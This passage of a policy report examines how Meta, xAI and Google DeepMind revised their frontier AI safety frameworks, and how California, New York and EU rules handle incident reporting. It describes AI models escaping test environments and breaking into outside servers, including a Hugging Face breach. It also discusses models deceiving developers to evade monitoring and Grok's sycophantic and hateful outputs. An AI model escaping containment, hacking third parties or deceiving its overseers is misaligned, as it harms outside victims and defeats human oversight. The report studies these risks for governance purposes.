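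Meta started from catastrophic outcomes, such as a fully automated break-in at a company with the best available defences. It then described how an attacker might cause such an outcome and asked whether its model would "uniquely enable" the attack. Under that wording, a model might not cross the threshold if a competitor's model could already enable the same attack.

In April 2026 Meta replaced this document with version 2, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which added loss of control as a risk. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) calls the new version "significantly updated and more rigorous" and argues that protections must keep pace as AI becomes more capable. That makes the revision anticipatory, although Meta published it alongside a safety report on its new Muse Spark model and may have timed it to the launch.

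Meta later disclosed an incident during model testing, one of several admissions by AI companies after the Hugging Face breach. The disclosure came at least three months after version 2, so it can't have prompted that version. The incident itself could have, if Meta knew about it before publishing version 2, as companies can take a long time to disclose incidents. OpenAI disclosed one of its own about eleven months after it happened. Meta doesn't appear to have published another version since, so there is no sign that the disclosure changed the framework.

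### xAI

xAI (2025) published a draft framework in February 2025 with eleven example thresholds, all of them numbers that it planned to settle later. Most were maximum scores on tests of dangerous knowledge or skill, which a model would have to stay below with its safeguards on. For instance, the example limit on a test of hacking knowledge was 50%, although OpenAI's GPT-4, then almost two years old, had scored 55.3%. Limits like these would have required strong safeguards.

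xAI had promised an updated version within three months but took six. 512 Pixels' *xAI Has Failed to Publish Final Version of Its Safety Policy* quotes a TechCrunch report on the missed deadline, which also mentioned a finding that Grok would undress photos of women on request. In July, xAI released Grok 4 without a safety report, according to Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*. Grok 4's hacking scores were above the draft's example limits, and the final framework, published in August, no longer contained those limits.

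On a strict reading, the limits in xAI's draft never applied to Grok 4, although it looks as if xAI removed a threshold because the model had crossed it. The draft covered only models "not currently in development", and xAI later disclosed that it had begun training Grok 4 around September 2024, five months before it published the draft. xAI could therefore publish demanding numerical limits without having to meet them soon, and it dropped most of them before they could affect a release.

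xAI (2025) set two numerical thresholds in its August *Risk Management Framework*. One was new, and required a model to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. The other came from the draft, and required a model to lie in fewer than half the cases on a test of honesty under pressure. The critic who wrote *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* said that xAI had dropped the draft's thresholds. That is slightly too strong, because the honesty limit survived, but neither of the August thresholds limits what a model is able to do.

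xAI also weakened its promises about emergencies. In the draft, it "would immediately notify" the police of an imminent threat and "would perform" a review afterwards. In the August version, it "may" do each of these things.

### Grok's public failures

Grok's best-known failures happened on the social network X. In May 2025 it began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the bot's instructions, started publishing those instructions and promised round-the-clock monitoring. In July Grok praised Hitler, and xAI apologised and removed the update it blamed. In January 2026, after users had made Grok produce sexualised images of women and children, X restricted Grok's image editing.

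xAI changed how it ran its product in response to these failures, but none of its frameworks mentions them. Six weeks after the Hitler posts, xAI wrote in its August framework that its models did not show "high levels of concerning propensities" in real use. By that it mainly meant lying and flattery, so the claim may be accurate, but the framework covered little of Grok's behaviour. Most of these failures, like the flattery in GPT-4o, fell far short of a catastrophe.

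xAI's August framework added a test for sycophancy, or excessive flattery, which the draft had not mentioned, but it set no limit on how much a model could flatter people. A footnote cites OpenAI's account of what went wrong with GPT-4o in April 2025. The addition is the clearest case among the three companies of a framework changing after another company's incident. Grok's own failure may have contributed, since Elon Musk, who runs xAI, had said after the Hitler posts that Grok was too eager to please.

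### Laws as a prompt

The next two revisions of xAI's framework followed new legal requirements. xAI dated the first 30 December 2025, two days before California's SB 53 took effect, and stated that it complied with the law (xAI, 2025). xAI adopted the law's definition of a catastrophe, which lowered its threshold from 100 deaths to 50 deaths or serious injuries. It also promised to update the framework "in response to incidents". The law is a more likely explanation for this revision than the image scandal, which was just beginning, because xAI is unlikely to have written a compliance document in a few days.

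xAI (2026) removed that promise in June 2026. A serious incident may now lead to a new evaluation of a model, and xAI will investigate the causes, but it only "may" use what it learns to change how it manages risk. The two numerical thresholds have gone too, so the number in the published text has fallen from eleven to two to none. xAI may have given regulators more detail, since the EU's Code of Practice, a set of guidelines for complying with its AI Act, lets companies publish a summary of their frameworks.

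The June version is stricter in other ways. In December xAI judged its models less capable at hacking than human professionals and relied on training them to refuse obvious criminal requests. By June it accepted that the most advanced models could already give attackers meaningful help, and it described specific tests and filters to address this. It also promised a full risk assessment every year.

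xAI's security goal now covers insiders and state-backed attackers. In August 2025, just after the company claimed it could protect its models from a motivated non-state thief, Musk said an engineer had stolen xAI's code. The theft could have prompted the change, but xAI doesn't mention it, and much of the new security section uses the EU code's terms.

### What the revisions have in common

The table classifies the revisions by their stated or most likely prompt.

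| Company and date | Prompt | Type | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Argument about deceptive models | Anticipatory | Tightened: a new risk covered |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Research and experience of using the framework | Anticipatory | Mixed: manipulation added, several promises made vaguer |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Wish to catch risks earlier | Anticipatory | Mostly tightened |
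| Meta, April 2026 | Forecast of more capable AI, and perhaps a launch | Anticipatory | Probably tightened: loss of control added |
| xAI, August 2025 | Replacement of a draft, with one clause from OpenAI's incident | Mostly neither | Mostly loosened |
| xAI, December 2025 | California law | Neither | Slightly tightened |
| xAI, June 2026 | EU code | Neither | Mixed: more threats covered, numerical thresholds removed |

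Studies of more companies also suggest that incidents have had little role in the frameworks. In December 2025, shortly before xAI added its short-lived promise, METR compared the clauses in which twelve companies explain how they will update their policies. Five give a schedule, ranging from six months to a year, and others refer to better science or new technology. None of the clauses lists an incident as a reason to revise, though an incident could give Google DeepMind the "reasonable grounds" it requires for an early update.

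METR quotes the policies without scoring them, but the non-profit SaferAI scored them in *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, using 65 criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Two researchers did the initial scoring and two others checked it. Anthropic scored highest, with 34%. Meta scored 21%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 16%. The scores measure what companies have written down, so a company that keeps few of its promises can still score well.

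Only Google DeepMind and xAI published revisions that SaferAI could compare in detail. SaferAI lists seven changes that lowered their scores, five at Google DeepMind and two at xAI, and found no change log giving reasons for them. The lists leave out improvements, such as Google DeepMind's new threshold for manipulation, so they don't show that the revisions were weaker overall. Neither SaferAI nor METR counted revisions across the industry, so their work can't show how often companies change a framework without announcing it.

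The Future of Life Institute ranks companies on their safety practices more broadly. In its summer 2026 index, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth. xAI fell from fourth to seventh and received a failing grade, even though it had revised its framework three times in the previous twelve months.

### Learning from incidents or copying

Companies seem to borrow from one another's frameworks. In June 2026 xAI defined weapons risk as models helping with "the development, preparation, and/or execution" of a threat, the same words Google DeepMind had used nine months earlier. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) says that a broader conversation about such frameworks informed it.

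Companies may also copy clauses that weaken a framework. Anthropic revised its framework in October 2024 to let it take careless competitors into account. OpenAI made a similar change in April 2025, and Google DeepMind did so in September 2025. The order is consistent with imitation, but all three faced the same competition and could have reached the idea independently.

Similar wording can also come from a common legal source. OpenAI's governance document of May 2026 and xAI's June framework cover the same four risks, and both companies wrote them with the EU code in mind. Google DeepMind's condition for an early update also closely follows a sentence in the code. Someone who compared the company documents without considering the law would mistake much of this similarity for copying.

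It is harder to show that a company learned from someone else's incident. At their past rates of revision, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have about a 60% chance that at least one of them would, by coincidence, publish a new version within two months of an incident. The sycophancy test is better evidence than timing because xAI cited the incident and added a clause on the same subject.

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI do not appear to have revised their frameworks since the Hugging Face breach in July 2026. All three had already published new versions between April and June, and they can tighten their controls without changing the text, so they may still have learned from the breach. For example, Google's October report on Gemini 4 Argon has a section on monitoring models and preventing them from acting against their developers' wishes, but Google may have planned those measures before the breach.

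## Laws that require scheduled reviews and incident reports

Companies wrote their first safety frameworks voluntarily, but lawmakers in Europe and several American states now require large developers to review them on a schedule and to report certain incidents. These rules could prompt revisions both before and after incidents, because a review can find a weakness before it does harm and a report can reveal one that the review missed. How well this works depends largely on what counts as an incident and whether a report must lead to a new review of the framework.

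### California's SB 53

SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The law's text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires these developers to write, publish and comply with a framework on ten subjects. One subject is how the developer will update the framework, including "any criteria that trigger updates", which the developer chooses.

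Companies must comply with their frameworks, so a promise is legally binding for as long as it stays in the framework. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company covered.

The company must review its framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate". After a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new text and a justification. It doesn't need approval for a change, even one that loosens the framework. The company may not make a materially misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

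The law defines a "critical safety incident" as any of four events:

- Someone accesses, changes or steals a model's weights without permission, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm. The law sets the scale at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
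- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to bring out such behaviour.

Only the last can apply before anyone has been harmed. The developer must report an incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Large developers must also send the office summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, normally every three months, whether or not anything has gone wrong.

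### The European Union's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to manage the models' risks and report serious incidents. A company can show that it complies by signing the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), which sets out what signatories must do about safety and security.

A signatory must assess its framework every 12 months, or sooner if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has undermined the framework or will. Those grounds include a planned change in how the company develops models, a likely change in what a model can do, and a serious incident or near miss that suggests the risks are unacceptable. The incident can involve another company's model if the two models are similar. The assessment covers the company's present models, its plans for the next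 12 months, and any failures to follow the framework. The company must then make any appropriate update without undue delay and explain in a changelog what changed and why.

Under this clause, either a forecast or an incident can start a review, which SB 53 leaves to each company.

The deadline for a first incident report depends on the harm. A company has two days after a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five after a serious cybersecurity breach, as BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains. It has ten days after a death, and 15 after serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. Reports go to the European Commission's AI Office. The company must send updates every four weeks while the incident is unresolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

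These rules have applied to new models since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

### New York and the federal government

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed amendments on 27 March 2026, according to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), which also gives the effective date. The amendments brought the Act close to California's SB 53, but a few details are stricter. SB 53 requires a framework to describe how the company "approaches" each subject, while *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421* (Public.Law) requires it to describe "in detail" how the company "handles" each one. New York's Department of Financial Services can also write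 further rules without new legislation.

A company in New York will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, or 24 if someone's life or health is in imminent danger. Under the New York State Senate's published text, the 72 hours begin when the company decides that an incident has happened or learns enough to reasonably believe one has, so it can't postpone the deadline by delaying its decision. This could have mattered in June 2026, when OpenAI's on-call staff saw an alert and let the test continue.

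The amendments also removed a useful provision from the bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025. That provision counted it as a safety incident if a model acted on its own without a user's request and this clearly showed an increased risk of critical harm, even when nobody had been hurt.

Illinois has enacted a frontier AI law too, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). No federal statute appears to override the states. DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency* (2025) reports that President Trump ordered federal agencies in December 2025 to challenge state laws that interfere with a "minimally burdensome national standard", but an executive order alone can't repeal a state law.

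On 29 September 2026 the White House published its Accord on Super Intelligence. The signatories are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It is voluntary, so it creates no legal duty to report an incident. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The White House has separately taken steps towards an incident hotline with China.

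### A worked example

Suppose a developer is testing an unreleased model's hacking ability. The model escapes the test environment and copies confidential files from another company's server. Nobody is hurt, and the damage comes to a few million dollars.

Under SB 53, the first three kinds of incident don't fit, because there was no injury and the loss is far below $1 billion. The fourth might fit if the model also hid its activity from the developer's monitoring, but breaking into a stranger's server doesn't by itself deceive the developer. In the real case, California officials likewise said that the Hugging Face breach did not meet the law's reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*.

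The EU code looks more promising, since it covers serious cybersecurity breaches and sets a five-day deadline for reporting them. But the AI Act's definition of a serious incident doesn't list such breaches. The code and the Commission's guidelines add them, and neither is binding, although LawAI considers the two together the most authoritative reading of the Act short of a court ruling. The developer could also argue that the Act covers only models it puts on the European market, not a research model it never means to release. If the five-day deadline did apply to the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI's report was due by 25 July, eight days before the Commission gained enforcement powers.

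| Law | Who receives reports | Deadline | Report required in this example? | Must the framework change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | California Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | No, unless the model also deceived its developer | No |
| EU code | AI Office | 5 days | Probably, if the code covers unreleased models | No, but the company may have to reassess it |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | An office in New York's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Probably not | No |

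None of the three would require a developer to change its framework just because an incident happened. In California, a company whose framework promises an update after an incident would have to keep that promise. But a law that makes promises binding without specifying which ones to make gives companies a reason to promise less. xAI promised such an update in December 2025 and removed the promise six months later, though this is only one case and xAI may have had other reasons.

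### Proposals since the breach

OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, but in August 2026 it asked California to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor these models for conduct that "could bypass a third party’s security controls" and compromise confidential information (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). This requirement would cover the worked example, and the word "could" might extend it to near misses.

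An expert quoted in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) suggested that the new rules might also protect OpenAI's lead, because competitors would find them harder to afford. That may well be true, but a break-in by a smaller company's model does the victim as much damage.

In 2024, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill because he wanted rules based on empirical evidence. In September 2026, he ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans. The order revived parts of the vetoed bill, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) lists the resulting recommendations, released on 18 November: baseline standards set by the state, independent testing during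 training, wider incident reporting and the power to order an emergency shutdown. The state could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs its own successor without human input.

Supporters of waiting could say the process worked as it should, since the governor acted on the evidence once it arrived. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, thinks Newsom should have signed the first one. The November proposals are still only recommendations.

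Amodei's outline for legislation, published at the end of November, has five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, independent evaluators who work inside the companies, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and a slower pace at the frontier. Amodei would focus mainly on what companies do before harm occurs, and none of the five headings mentions incident reports. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, describes the prospect for 2027, when Democrats take control of Congress, as "a federal floor, not a ceiling", which would leave states free to pass stricter laws.

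### Whether reports will supply enough cases

California does not have to publish its first summary of critical safety incidents until 2027, and there appears to be no official count of incidents reported under any of these laws. The first summary may be nearly empty. The governor's office refers to "dozens of recent incidents" in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms, but the best known of them didn't qualify for a report. If one escape in 50 caused a reportable injury, 50 escapes would produce one report on average, with a 36% chance of none (0.98⁵⁰). An empty summary would therefore be little evidence of how safe the companies were.

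The definition of an incident determines which events a regulator hears about, much as legal rules determine which disputes reach a court. Gillian Hadfield, one of the four experts who advised California on the November recommendations, argued in 1992 that judges see a biased sample of conduct. A regulator that hears only about deaths, injuries and billion-dollar losses also sees a biased sample. That sample leaves out near misses, which are more common and let regulators learn with less harm done.

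The EU code handles near misses better. A near miss can trigger a framework assessment, and a company reporting a serious incident must include related patterns it has found, such as data on near misses. But the code doesn't require a report for a near miss alone.

The rules also differ in what a report must contain. California requires the date, the reason the event qualifies, a short description, and whether the company was using the model internally. The EU code also calls for the chain of events, a root cause analysis, and the company's response. These details are closer to what someone would need to write a better safeguard. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that warning signs are often scattered or overwritten by the time a company learns of an incident, so the Commission wants companies to keep records beforehand.

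SB 53 exempts incident reports from public records requests, and the yearly summary will combine and anonymise them. This protects trade secrets and details of unfixed flaws. California officials may share a report with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. The law does not name other developers as recipients, so a lesson might not reach them, as happened after Davis-Besse. The office could still warn developers in general terms.

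Fear of punishment could also deter companies from reporting incidents. OpenAI voluntarily disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach. California's attorney general opened an investigation in September and then served a subpoena (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). In November the state sued, calling the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). The suit may be justified, and it gives every developer a reason to take more care. But the attorney general can also receive reports made under SB 53, so a company deciding whether a borderline event qualifies has to consider that its report could be used as evidence against it. The Commission says reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but this is weaker protection than pilots get from NASA's programme.

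SB 53 partly offsets its reliance on developers to report incidents. It lets members of the public, including victims such as Hugging Face, report them too, and it protects employees who report serious dangers.

### What the laws do to the frameworks

Someone also has to use the reports. California's Office of Emergency Services must review the reports developers send, but SB 53 doesn't require the office to investigate causes or recommend fixes. Without such a duty, reports could accumulate unused, as the records of close calls near Reagan National Airport did.

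Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) argues more broadly that SB 53 produces only "disclosure of intentions" when catastrophic risk calls for proven abilities and verified compliance. AEI replies that transparency is the right place to start because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, see the law's purpose as producing evidence for later policies, and they accept that California still needs to strengthen independent assessment and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. Both sides could accept SB 53 as a first step, but they would judge it differently if nothing had been added to it in five years.

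Compliance documents may also displace fuller policies. Anthropic and OpenAI each wrote a separate document to comply with the new laws and kept their older frameworks. The yearly review requirement probably applies only to the compliance document. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has gone about 20 months without a new version, and a company in that position could meet its legal duty by reviewing only its compliance document. If the two documents came to differ, the stricter promises might be in the older framework, which no regulator enforces.

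### Review dates, expiry clauses and automatic triggers

In *Planned Adaptation in Risk Regulation* (2010), a study of adaptive regulation, Lawrence McCray, Kenneth Oye and Arthur Petersen looked for American health, safety and environmental programmes that revised their rules when new knowledge appeared and also tried to produce that knowledge. They found few. National air quality standards came close, since the law requires a scientific review every five years, but the Environmental Protection Agency has often missed the deadline, and outside groups have had to sue to get a review finished.

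SB 53 requires incident reports and a yearly review that can revise the framework, but it doesn't require the review to consider the reports. The EU code, by contrast, makes serious incidents and near misses grounds for an early assessment.

In *Adaptive Regulation* (2019), Lori Bennear and Jonathan Wiener distinguish automatic adaptation, where a rule changes in a preset way when certain data arrive, from discretionary adaptation, where someone reviews the evidence and decides. Automatic changes are quick and hard to lobby against, but they work only if the drafters chose the right thing to measure. A person with discretion can respond to surprises but can also delay or give in to pressure. Frequent changes of either kind make it harder for companies to plan.

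A fixed review date lets a review begin without anyone having to admit a failure. But if reviews are yearly and an incident happens on a random day, the next review is six months away on average. In 2026, less than three weeks after OpenAI accepted responsibility for the Hugging Face breach, it announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra. A yearly review is a reasonable minimum when nothing has called the framework into question, but it is far too slow to be the only response to a breach.

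Expiry clauses would be safer on permissions than on safeguards, because the stronger protection would return if no one renewed the permission. For instance, if OpenAI ever lowered its requirements because a rival was careless, the reduction could expire after six months unless the company published new reasons for it.

An automatic trigger works better for starting a review than for deciding its outcome. A law could require a developer to reassess its framework within 30 days of any unauthorised access to an outside system and publish the result. Nobody would have to write the new safeguard in advance, and the company could not skip the review by deciding that the event was too minor. The EU code does not go this far because the company itself judges whether it has "reasonable grounds".

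Laws also need revising. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update three definitions in SB 53 that determine which models and developers the law covers. These do not include the definition of a critical safety incident, which failed to cover the Hugging Face breach.
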